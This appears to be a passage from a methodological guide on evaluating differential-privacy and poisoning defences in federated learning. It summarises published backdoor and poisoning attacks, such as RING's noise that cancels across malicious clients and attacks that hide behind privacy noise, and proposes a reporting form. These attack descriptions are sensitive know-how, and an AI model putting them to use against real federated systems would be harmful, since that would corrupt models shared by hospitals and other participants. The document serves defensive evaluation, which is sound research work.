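A random seed determines the initial weights, the order of the data and the noise, and often the data split as well. Over ten seeds on the 49 hospitals, SCAFFOLD had a mean AUC of 0.819 with a standard deviation of 0.004, and FedAvg had a mean of 0.813 with a standard deviation of 0.005. If one paper had run SCAFFOLD once and another had run FedAvg once, each on its own split, the difference between their AUCs would have had a standard deviation of √(0.004² + 0.005²) ≈ 0.0064. FedAvg would have come out ahead about one time in six. Tertulino and colleagues gave all methods the same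 split for each seed, and SCAFFOLD won in all ten. Paired runs like these can reveal differences smaller than the spread between seeds.

Three runs, a common number, are too few for a formal test. With n seeds, a two-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a standard test for paired results, cannot give a p-value below 2/2ⁿ, which is 0.25 for three seeds, 0.06 for five and 0.002 for ten. In private training, results often vary little between runs, but not always. Mokhtari and colleagues measured standard deviations below half a point for most models, but for one X-ray model a change that added 0.2 points came with a standard deviation of 1.5.

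### Public pretraining for all or for none

A model pretrained on public images has far less to learn from the private ones. Mokhtari and colleagues trained the same network on EyePACS at ε = 3 and reached an AUC of 56.5% from scratch and 79.2% after pretraining on ImageNet. In this setting, a new defence with pretraining would therefore beat a baseline without it by more than 20 points, even if both used the same private algorithm.

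Mokhtari and colleagues propose separate categories for no public data, ImageNet, the web collection LAION-2B, and any public data. The last category also needs a row for a pretrained model that has seen no private data (ε = 0). On CIFAR-10 such a model was almost perfect, so a private method could report high accuracy there without learning anything from the private images. On the retina photographs, the same model did no better than guessing.

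Pretraining isn't always obvious from a method's description. *Private Training & Data Generation by Clustering Embeddings* (2025) reports a new best private result on CIFAR-10 with a small network trained on synthetic embeddings. Embeddings are numerical summaries that a larger network computes from images. If that larger network learned from public data, the result belongs with those of other pretrained methods.

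### Whose accuracy the average measures

In the care-unit federation, the emergency department accounted for 79% of all hospital stays, so the overall AUC mostly measures how well the model works there. Under SCAFFOLD, the AUC ranged from 0.776 in the surgical intensive care unit to 0.893 on a medical ward. A defence could ruin the predictions for a small unit and barely change the overall AUC.

Privacy defences can cause this kind of harm because they clip updates and add noise. Suppose the clipping length is 1, a typical client sends an update of length 1.25 and a client with unusual patients sends one of length 5. Clipping keeps 80% of the typical client's update but only 20% of the unusual client's, and the noise then hides some of what is left. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) derives separate bounds on the test loss for each class and for majority and minority groups,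 to explain why DP-SGD harms some of them more.

Whether a defence looks unfair also depends on the measure. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025) compared groups of people in several datasets. On Adult, DP-SGD widened the gap in accuracy between groups but not the gap in AUC. On ACSEmployment, a set of employment records, it widened the gap in AUC but not the gap in accuracy. The evaluator should choose the measure before seeing the results, or report both.

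Poisoning defences need the same check. The attack on FEMNIST described above lowered global accuracy to 66%, and Khan and colleagues used FedRecover to raise it to 74%. When they repeated the recovery with a detector that misjudged half the malicious clients and half the honest ones, every client's accuracy ended up below the 66% global accuracy measured before recovery.

A comparison should therefore report the average accuracy, the accuracy for each class, the spread across clients and the result for the worst-served tenth of clients. Each client needs enough test data for these figures to be meaningful. Tertulino and colleagues included only sites with at least 100 deaths, so even the smallest site had about 25 deaths for testing.

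If clients adapt the model to their own data before using it, the evaluator should measure accuracy after that step. FedCluster, a robust rule that keeps only the largest group of similar updates, had the lowest AUC of the seven methods on the care units, at 0.867. After each unit trained the model for one more pass on its own records, FedCluster reached 0.891, slightly ahead of SCAFFOLD at 0.889. Testing only the shared model would have overstated how much performance these units lost by using FedCluster.

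## Testing privacy noise and poisoning defences in one system

Many federated systems need protection from both a curious server and dishonest clients. Adding the accuracy lost to privacy noise in one paper to the accuracy lost to poisoning in another can overestimate or underestimate the combined loss by many points.

### A combined design

Xia and colleagues' system adds compression to DP and robust aggregation. Each of the 15 users adds noise to its gradient, combines it with its earlier ones to smooth out some of the noise, and multiplies the result by a random matrix that shortens it to a tenth of its length or less. The server applies a robust rule to these shortened vectors and converts the result back to full size.

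The random matrix, called a Johnson-Lindenstrauss transform, barely changes the distances between updates, which rules such as Krum depend on. Another compression method, sending only the largest entries, does not generally preserve those distances. In a CIFAR-10 test with label flipping, the transform reached 59.6% accuracy and the largest-entries method reached 53.0%. The transform was already 4.2 points ahead without attackers, so only 2.4 of the 6.6 points reflect better robustness.

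The table shows accuracy on Fashion-MNIST with the trimmed mean and three malicious users. The Min-Sum attack keeps the malicious updates close to the honest ones.

| | Noise multiplier 0.1 | Noise multiplier 1 (published ε = 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, no attack | 84.0% | 75.8% |
| Label flipping | 83.6% | 60.3% |
| Min-Sum | 75.7% | 74.7% |
| Four other attacks | 82.4–83.6% | 72.9–73.6% |

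The extra noise causes a loss of 8.2 points without an attack, and label flipping causes a loss of 0.4 points at low noise. Adding the two losses gives a predicted result of 75.4%, but the system reached only 60.3%. The same calculation for Min-Sum gives 67.5%, but the system reached 74.7%. Results with Krum or the median at a noise multiplier of 1 were similar, at 59% to 60% under label flipping and 72% to 75% under the other five attacks. A researcher who tested only Min-Sum could conclude that noise makes the system more robust, and one who tested only label flipping could conclude the opposite.

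The evaluator therefore needs to run the same system with neither noise nor attack, with noise alone, with the attack alone, and with both, then repeat all four runs with plain averaging. Xia and colleagues' baseline has noise but no attackers, so it doesn't show how much of the 60.3% is due to the robust rule. Their CIFAR-10 tests all have ε above 300, so only the Fashion-MNIST tests provide evidence at a meaningful privacy level.

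### How noise hides a poisoned update

Many robust rules look for updates that lie far from the others. Suppose clients clip their updates to length 10 and add noise with a standard deviation of 0.9 to each of 100,000 weights. This is about the noise that Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) needed for ε = 1 on MNIST in *Your Privacy My Cloak*. The noise in one update then has a length of 0.9 × √100,000 ≈ 285. The squared distance between two honest updates is about 162,000 and varies by about 720 by chance. A poisoned update that points exactly the opposite way adds at most 20² = 400 to this squared distance, which is well within the chance variation.

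Li and colleagues measured the same effect. Without noise, the attackers' updates pointed in similar directions and lay close together. With noise, the cosine similarity of every pair was close to zero, and the distances between malicious and honest updates overlapped with the distances between honest updates.

Noise can also let malicious updates lie further from the honest ones without being rejected. *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack on Multi-Krum that exploits this. Malicious clients train to increase the loss, then pull their update towards the centre of the honest updates until it is as close as the nearest honest one. In the example above, that distance is about 280, almost all of it noise. If three identical malicious updates are among the ten that Multi-Krum averages,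 they can shift the result by 0.3 × 280 = 84 in a harmful direction, while no honest update has a useful part longer than 10.

Theory confirms that the combination has a cost of its own. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, consider n clients with m records each, of whom f are malicious. The honest clients add noise themselves, because they don't trust the server. Up to logarithmic factors, the training error is at least of the order of

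d/(ε²nm²) + (f/n) · 1/(ε²m²) + (f/n) · G²

where d is the number of weights and G measures heterogeneity. The first term is the cost of privacy alone and the third that of robustness alone. The second appears only when a system needs both. It is f/d times the first, so it is tiny for a large model with a few attackers. But the known upper bounds for rules such as the median have an extra factor of d in this term, which makes it f times the privacy cost. With three attackers, the median could therefore pay up to three times the cost of privacy again, though an upper bound doesn't prove that it does.

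The proof of the lower bound requires a very small ε, below about 0.016 for 15 clients with 4,000 records each. The bound also concerns training error, and *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (2026) points out that the effect on new data is less clear.

Experiments at ordinary budgets show a similar conflict. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) tested 20 simulated institutions, a quarter of them malicious. The trimmed mean with DP had roughly four times the F1 score of plain averaging on the rarer class, but its advantage narrowed as the noise increased. The paper recommends tuning the noise and the trimming together. In *On the Tradeoff between Privacy Preservation and Byzantine-Robustness in Decentralized Learning* (2023), where clients train without a server, accuracy under attack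 fell as the noise lowered ε from 4.72 to 1.77. Noise also lowers accuracy without an attack, so an evaluator has to subtract that loss before attributing the drop to the defence.

If clients trust the server, it can compare their updates before adding noise. Allouah and colleagues cite results showing that privacy and robustness then help each other. But the server must calibrate the noise to the robust aggregation rule it uses. Suppose the clipping limit is 1 and five clients send −1, −1, −1, 1 and 1 for one weight. If one of the first three changes its value to 1, the mean moves by 0.4 and the median by 2. Noise calibrated for the mean would be five times too small for the median, and the reported ε would be too low.

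*Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025) proposes a compromise between local and central DP for an untrusted server. Each pair of clients shares a random seed for noise that cancels, like the masks in secure aggregation, and each client also adds some independent noise. To resist poisoning, the aggregation rule repeatedly finds the direction in which the updates differ most and gives less weight to the updates farthest out in that direction. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the method did much better than local DP and came close to central DP. Its privacy guarantee depends on how many clients share their seeds with the server. If all of them do, only the independent noise is left, as in local DP. A table should therefore state the assumed number of colluding clients next to ε.

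### What secure aggregation blocks and clipping allows

Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server, but Krum, the median and most backdoor detectors need them. *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) notes that secure aggregation protocols are mainly designed for sums and that it is unclear whether they are compatible with robust rules. A paper can't claim both the privacy of secure aggregation and Krum's accuracy under attack unless it shows how the server runs Krum.

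*FORTA* (2025) describes protocols that use extra cryptography to compare updates, often by their pairwise distances, without giving the server the updates themselves. If the server learns those distances, the privacy attack in the test should have access to them too. The evaluator also has to measure the extra computation, because medians and nearest neighbours are much harder to compute under encryption than sums.

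Clipping is compatible with both privacy and poisoning defence. If 100 clients' updates are clipped to length 1, five malicious clients can contribute at most 0.05 to the average. But if the honest updates partly cancel and contribute only 0.1, the attackers can still undo half of each round's progress.

The clipping limit holds only if someone enforces it. In *SecureAFL* (2026), the server clips the updates it receives. Under secure aggregation, clients clip their own updates, so a malicious client can skip clipping. *DP-Hype* (2025), a private method for choosing training settings, suggests using a secure aggregation protocol that can check the inputs. Without such a check, the test should include attackers who don't clip.

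### Attackers who add the noise and attackers who skip it

The evaluator also has to decide whether malicious clients add the required noise. An attacker who can only change a client's data leaves the noise in place, while one who controls the training software can remove it. Noise weakens a malicious update but also hides it, so neither assumption is always worse for the defence.

Li and colleagues tested both choices against six backdoor defences. In each round, 30 of 120 clients took part, six of them malicious, and each client ran DP-SGD on its own records. These are the attack success rates on MNIST at ε = 5. The last column is for their new attack, RING:

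| Defence | Attackers add noise | Attackers skip noise | RING |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSight | 95.6% | 10.7% | 100% |
| Flame | 69.3% | 11.4% | 100% |
| Multi-Krum | 77.5% | 100% | 100% |
| MESAS | 79.6% | 99.8% | 98.1% |
| FreqFed | 12.1% | 100% | 100% |
| FLShield | 82.2% | 91.9% | 100% |

DeepSight, which compares how the submitted models behave, appears to work very well if the attackers skip the noise and hardly at all if they add it. FreqFed, which looks for clusters in the frequency patterns of the updates, shows the opposite pattern. Li and colleagues explain such differences with the retention rate, the share of updates that pass a defence's filter. DeepSight kept 4% of the malicious updates sent without noise and 100% of those sent with it.

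RING avoids the choice by adding noise that cancels out across the malicious clients. Each one draws random noise and subtracts the group's average. If four clients draw 2, −1, 3 and 0 for one weight, the average is 1 and they add 1, −2, 2 and −1, which sum to zero. Each update looks noisy, but the server's average contains the full backdoor. Across all datasets and defences, RING succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 58% for attackers who added ordinary noise and 52% for those who added none.

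RING needs at least two malicious clients in the same round. With only two, their noise is exactly opposite, which MESAS detected, holding the attack's success rate on MNIST to 3.9%. With four malicious clients, the success rate was 93.5%. When the server selected clients at random and 5% were malicious, only half the rounds included at least two malicious clients, and RING's success rate on MNIST without a defence was 38%. A realistic cross-device test would probably show a weaker attack.

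Wang and colleagues found that the aggregation rule also matters for untargeted attacks. They had three of 20 clients reverse their training on Fashion-MNIST. With client-side DP-SGD and Multi-Krum, the attack raised the error rate from 22.4% to 30.6% when the attackers added noise, but only to 22.5% when they didn't. With the trimmed mean and PrivateFL, a variant in which each client also has a private input layer, the attack raised the error rate from 22.3% to 30.4% with noise and to 55.5% without. A test should run the attack both with and without attacker noise and report the worse result for each defence.

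Under distributed DP, clients who skip their share of the noise raise everyone else's ε, just as dropouts do. *DP-Hype* suggests the same remedy, having every client add extra noise, but that fails if most clients are fake. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) warns that a malicious server can choose corrupted clients itself. The privacy claim and the poisoning test should therefore assume the same number of dishonest clients.

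### Poisoning results at different privacy budgets

Wang and colleagues also studied how the privacy budget changes the damage from poisoning when clients add their own noise. For client-side DP-SGD and PrivateFL, they chose the noise multiplier σ and computed ε with an accountant:

| σ | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 33 | 13 | 8 | 2.5 | 0.75 |

At ε = 0.75, attackers who controlled 5% to 10% of clients did severe damage even with robust aggregation. With 20 clients, that is one or two participants, a realistic number for a group of hospitals. Part of the damage may come from the noise itself, so the result should be compared with the error at σ = 5.0 without attackers.

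σ is hard to compare between experiments because the same value can give a different ε when the training settings differ. On CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5 gave ε = 85 under one set of training settings and ε = 33 under another.

The third protocol, LDP-FL, takes ε as a direct setting. The client randomly replaces each weight with one of two values. At ε = 0.75, a weight at the top of the allowed range becomes the higher value with probability 68%, and one at the bottom does so with probability 32%. The ratio of these probabilities is e^0.75, so this ε covers one weight in one round. Simple addition over the 50 rounds of the MNIST test gives an ε of 37.5 for a single weight, and the client sends all of its weights. The original protocol also shuffles the weights to limit this privacy loss, but an ε of 0.75 still isn't comparable with an ε of 13 for a whole DP-SGD run.

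The mismatch can affect the entire comparison. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and no attack, LDP-FL had an error rate of 21.7% at its ε of 2.5, while client-side DP-SGD had 36.8% at ε = 85. LDP-FL with Multi-Krum was also the most robust combination across different data splits. LDP-FL may protect each client less, even though these results make it look more private, accurate and robust. The evaluator should convert both ε values to the same privacy unit, covering the whole run, before comparing attack results.

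### When a collapsed model looks like a successful defence

In LDP-FL, training remained stable at ε = 0.674 but failed at 0.673, where the error rate jumped to about 88.7%. On MNIST, a model that has learned nothing and always answers "1" has about the same error rate, because 1,135 of the 10,000 test images show that digit.

Such a model makes a backdoor's success rate meaningless. These are Li and colleagues' results at ε = 0.5 with attackers who add the required noise:

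| | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no defence | 68.2% | 12.1% |
| CIFAR-10, Flame | 0.02% | 10.7% |
| MNIST, no defence | 99.96% | 11.35% |
| MNIST, Flame | 99.4% | 11.4% |

Flame groups updates by direction, removes outliers, then clips the rest and adds a little noise. With this defence, the model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 10.7%, hardly better than guessing among ten equally common classes. The privacy noise had already ruined the model, which reached only 12.0% without any attack or defence. The attack success rate of 0.02% is therefore weak evidence that Flame works, because a model that gives nearly every image the same label, and not the attacker's, will have a rate near zero.

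The MNIST results show the opposite error. The accuracy of 11.35% suggests that the model classified almost every image as "1". If "1" was also the attacker's target, the attack success rate would be close to 100% even without a backdoor.

The retention rate can show that a low attack success rate didn't come from detection. When Li and colleagues ran RING against Flame on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.5, the attack succeeded 4.5% of the time, although Flame kept every malicious update and only 42% of the honest ones.

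The same problem affects tests of stronger defences. When Li and colleagues added central noise on the server to defend against RING, the attack's success rate on MNIST fell from 99.9% to 42.5%, but accuracy also fell from 88.2% to 11.2%. The evaluator should set a minimum accuracy before the test, based on the unattacked model at the same ε and on a model that always gives the same answer. Any result below the minimum should count as a failure to train, whatever the attack's success rate.

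By this standard, the MNIST results at ε = 5 are stronger evidence against the six defences than the CIFAR-10 results, because accuracy stayed near 90% in most of the MNIST tests. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues raised ε to 20 to keep the model useful, but its accuracy without a defence was still only 27% to 36%.

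## Reporting a comparison so that others can check it

Readers can check a published result only if the paper states the settings behind it. One short calculation showed that Xia and colleagues' ε of 4.5 was slightly too low. This check was possible because they had published the batch size, the noise, the number of steps and the accountant.

### What existing guidance covers

The closest thing to an official guide is NIST's Special Publication 800-226, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), which helps organisations judge claims about DP. According to NIST, the final version uses more precise language than the December 2023 draft (Near and Darais) and includes flow charts and sample code. The draft describes the guidelines as a first step towards a standard.

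The draft illustrates the privacy unit with a shop that sells 632 lattes in a month, 610 of them to one customer. If the unit is a single purchase, an attacker who knows everyone else's purchases may still work out whether this customer bought fewer than 30 or more than 200.

Another example concerns δ. Zero-concentrated DP has one parameter, ρ, and a standard formula converts it to a pair:

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ))

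Converting ρ = 0.1 gives ε ≈ 1.45 at δ = 10⁻² and ε ≈ 4.39 at δ = 10⁻²⁰, although both pairs describe the same guarantee. Near and Darais advise reporting the original parameter next to the converted pair, so that others can convert it for the δ they need. For Gaussian noise, the evaluator can report μ, as Gomez and colleagues recommend.

In *We Need a Standard*, Dibia, Lu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 DP experts about what a privacy label for DP systems should contain. They sorted the answers into nine categories:

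- privacy parameters such as ε and δ
- the privacy unit
- usefulness
- the mechanism that adds the noise
- the algorithm's settings, such as the clipping length
- the deployment model, which determines who holds the raw data
- results of attacks
- the statistical meaning of the guarantee
- other details, such as the software and who vetted it

One expert said that everything besides ε is overlooked, and seven experts specifically named the privacy unit. Dibia and colleagues mention a release of location data that described the unit so confusingly that other researchers thought the guarantee was weaker than claimed, and the publishers had to clarify the description.

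A complete label can still contain bad values. One expert suggested 1/√n as a practical δ for n records, which is about 0.004 for 60,000 records. With that δ, a program could publish about 245 randomly chosen records in full and still satisfy the definition of differential privacy, because each person's chance of exposure would be no more than δ.

The experts also disagreed about how much to disclose. One thought publishing the clipping length might be redundant next to the overall guarantee. Readers of a comparison need such settings to check the guarantee, though they may be redundant on a label for a finished product. Neither source covers dishonest clients, so a form for federated learning needs more fields.

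### The form

The evaluator fills in one copy for each defence and should enter "none" in any field that doesn't apply, because a blank could also mean that the evaluator forgot the field.

| Field | What to state | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy unit | One record, or everything one client holds | A record-level ε passes for a client-level one |
| Neighbouring relation | Add or remove, replace, or zero out | The same run can have ε = 4.4 or ε = 10.0 |
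| Who adds the noise | Server or clients, and whom the clients must trust | Readers rank a local ε against a central one |
| ε and δ, or μ | Total for the whole run, including tuning | An ε for one round or one weight looks like the total |
| Accountant | Software, version and original parameters | A loose old accountant makes a baseline look less private |
| Sampling scheme | Poisson, fixed-size or shuffled, as in the code, with the batch size | An ε of 0.96 may really be 15 or more |
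| Clients (N) and sampling rate (q) | Both numbers | A larger assumed population lowers ε without any change to the defence |
| Rounds | Number, local passes and stopping rule | Nobody can recompute ε or tell how long the attacker had |
| Data split | Method and parameter | Robust rules look strong because the data were even |
| Malicious share | Number of clients and percentage | 20% of five hospitals looks as plausible as 20% of a million phones |
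| How attackers are drawn | At random, on a schedule or a fixed number per round | A fixed number hides the rounds with too many attackers |
| Attacker's knowledge | Messages, models, data and rules the attacker knows | A defence looks strong because the attacker saw almost nothing |
| Adaptation | What the evaluator changed in the attack for this defence | Leakage looks like 2% when an adapted attack finds 28% |
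| Attack tuning | Number of trials and settings tried | The defence that faced the least effort wins |
| Undefended control | The same attack on an unprotected model | An attack that always fails makes every defence pass |
| Usefulness | Average, worst-served clients and choice of round | A collapsed model counts as a robust one |
| Seeds | Number of runs and the spread | Luck decides small gaps |
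| Costs | Communication, computation and storage | A method wins by using far more of them |

### Filling in the form for a published paper

Wang, Chiasserini and Schiller (2026) compare DP noise with partial encryption in *Balancing Privacy–Quality–Efficiency in Federated Learning through Round-Based Interleaving of Protection Techniques*. They use homomorphic encryption, which lets a server add up encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Clients encrypt only the weights with the largest gradients, to save time and bandwidth. The main new method, privacy interleaving, uses DP noise in some rounds and encryption in the others. Two further methods alternate rounds on real data with rounds on synthetic data. The baseline uses both noise and encryption in every round.

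The attacker is the server, which tries to rebuild clients' images with four published attacks. An attack succeeds if the original is the closest match to the rebuilt image. These are the entries for the tests on CIFAR-10:

| Field | What the paper states |
|---|---|
| Privacy unit | One record in the definition of DP, though the text also speaks of protecting "client-level data" |
| Neighbouring relation | Datasets differ in one sample, but not whether by adding or replacing it |
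| Who adds the noise | Each client |
| ε and δ | ε from 6.63 to above 10⁸, δ = 1/N for a dataset of size N |
| Accountant | Rényi DP, no software named |
| Sampling scheme | Blank, and no batch size |
| Clients and sampling rate | Three clients, apparently all in every round |
| Rounds | Until accuracy stops improving, with the exact rule |
| Data split | Dirichlet, α = 0.25, 0.5 and 1 |
| Malicious share, how attackers are drawn | None, since all clients are honest |
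| Attacker's knowledge | Model architecture, type of data and every unencrypted weight; in two attacks the server also alters the model |
| Adaptation | Blank |
| Attack tuning | 1,000 repetitions per setting to choose the noise, 200 for the final tests; no attack settings |
| Undefended control | Yes, with no noise and no encryption |
| Usefulness | Best test accuracy in any round |
| Seeds | Ten runs, averaged without the best and the worst |
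| Costs | Rounds, data sent per client and total time on a named processor |

Wang and colleagues documented resource use best, measuring it for every configuration. For example, the chosen methods sent about 130 MB per client at the strongest noise level and about 20 MB at several weaker ones. The weakest configurations also provide a useful control. Attacks on them reached peak success rates of 30% to 60%, so the failure of the same attacks elsewhere is some evidence of protection.

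The entry on who adds the noise needs some care because the paper calls its scheme local DP, but each client runs DP-SGD on its own records, which protects only individual records. Its ε is therefore not comparable with that of a scheme that hides everything a client holds. Fu and colleagues consider "local DP" too crude a label for federated systems without a trusted central server, since a client such as a hospital may run a trusted server for its own data.

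### What the ε values mean

Wang and colleagues set the noise multiplier σ, trained until accuracy levelled off and then computed ε:

| σ | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε at convergence | 117,000 | 14,700 | 1,090 | 53.6 | 12.5 | 6.63 |

Below σ = 0.05, ε exceeded 10⁸. Without encryption, σ = 0.1 was enough to keep the success of all four attacks below 0.5%. But ε is 14,700 at that level, which is too large for a meaningful formal privacy guarantee, so the noise is an empirical defence. The paper reports ε only as background and ranks the methods by attack success.

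Runs with different noise stop after different numbers of rounds, so the table combines the effects of noise and training time. If the Gaussian noise stays the same and all clients take part in every round, a run that has ε = 2.0 after 50 rounds would have ε = 4.4 after 200 (at δ = 10⁻⁵). Reporting the number of rounds next to each ε would let readers separate the two effects.

For each run, Wang and colleagues took the largest ε of any client, then averaged these values over ten runs. Taking the largest is right because every client should be covered, but an average of guarantees isn't a guarantee. If five runs ended at ε = 5 and five at ε = 8, the average of 6.5 would be too low for half of them. The stopping point also depends on the results, whereas standard privacy accounting assumes that the number of rounds was fixed beforehand. It would be safer to set a maximum number of rounds in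 advance and report the ε for that maximum.

The choice of δ = 1/N is borderline. Near and Darais point out that above this value, a program could publish one randomly chosen person's data and still satisfy the definition. DP-SGD does not do this, so the main problem is that the reported ε is hard to compare with others. A reader needs the batch size or the original Rényi parameters to calculate ε at δ = 10⁻⁵, and the paper gives neither.

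The table leaves out part of the privacy budget for two of the methods. The synthetic images come from a generator trained with ε = 10. If the generator was trained on the same private images, its budget has to be added, so a run that uses ε = 6.63 for noisy training would have a total of about 16.6.

Privacy interleaving has no total ε. After an encrypted round, each client decrypts the combined model, trains it with noise and sends the result unencrypted. The server then receives a model that includes the noiseless training from the encrypted rounds. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that no formal framework combines the two protections into one guarantee. Their strongest "privacy level", σ = 1 with full encryption, includes both noise-only training with ε = 6.63 and interleaving with no ε. Their finding that interleaving offers the best balance at high privacy is therefore based on comparing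 methods with different protection.

### What the attack results support

The attack success rate for interleaving is an average over rounds with noise and rounds with encryption. A server sees every round and can attack the weaker kind. If an attack succeeded 2% of the time in noisy rounds and never in encrypted ones, a schedule with one noisy round in four would have an average rate of 0.5% and pass the threshold. The evaluator should report the two rates separately and judge the method by the higher one.

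The final tests also include too few attacks to check the threshold. With 200 attacks on single images, one success is a rate of 0.5%, and zero successes are compatible with a true rate of up to 1.5% at 95% confidence. With the 1,000 repetitions used to choose the noise, that upper limit falls to 0.3%.

The blank under adaptation matters most for partial encryption, because the server chooses which weights to encrypt and so knows which ones are hidden from it. An adapted attack would leave those weights out and match only the rest, as the successful attacks on pruned gradients do. The paper describes no such step, and reports that encrypting 5% of the weights stopped one of the passive attacks. The choice of weights also depends on scores that clients compute from their gradients. If clients send these scores unencrypted, the server learns the size of each gradient entry before training begins.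 The paper doesn't specify whether clients encrypt the scores.

The ranking of methods depends on how much accuracy loss the evaluator accepts. At σ = 0.5 and 0.75 on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues selected interleaving when methods had to stay within 4 points of the best accuracy. When the limit was 10 points, they selected noise alone because it needed less communication. They set these limits after looking at how the limits affected the selection. Publishing the full accuracy and attack curves would let readers apply their own limits.

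A reader may conclude that modest noise stopped four published reconstruction attacks on a small network of 83,126 weights that three clients trained on small images. The results don't show how well the methods would work against an attacker who adapts to them, or against membership inference, which the paper did not test.

### What shared code and common frameworks add

Published code would supply several of the missing details, including the batch size, the sampling scheme and the attack settings. It would also resolve contradictions in the paper. Wang and colleagues say they accepted system costs up to 50% above the minimum, but one chart's caption gives 20%. They have promised to release their code once the paper is accepted.

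Missing code also distorts later comparisons. The same paper leaves out an attack because no public version reproduces its reported state-of-the-art results, and leaves out a rival defence because its code is unavailable. A defence can therefore go untested against an attack that might break it because nobody has published working code for that attack. Shared code has also helped to expose errors. Annamalai and colleagues had to read one group's code to learn that the group shuffled its data, and Tramèr and colleagues disproved a privacy claim by auditing a public program.

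Frameworks such as TFLlib and BackFed let evaluators run every defence with the same data split, client sampling and attacks. For differential privacy, Near and Darais strongly recommend well-tested libraries over custom code, because small mistakes can invalidate the privacy guarantee.

A tested library can still give wrong results if its inputs are wrong. Xia and colleagues used a respected privacy accountant for a sampling scheme that it doesn't cover. A shared error can shift every result in the same direction, and rerunning the code will reproduce it. Most published backdoor attacks, for example, add the trigger at a point in the program that a real attacker can't reach. Evaluators also still have to write an attack adapted to each new defence, because a framework's standard attacks can't replace it.

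Readers can't tell from the code for the final experiments how many settings the researchers tried before choosing the ones they used. A log of every run, including the failed ones, would show whether they put as much effort into the baseline as into the new method. Outsiders usually can't tell whether such a log is complete unless the researchers registered their plan in advance or an independent group ran the comparison.
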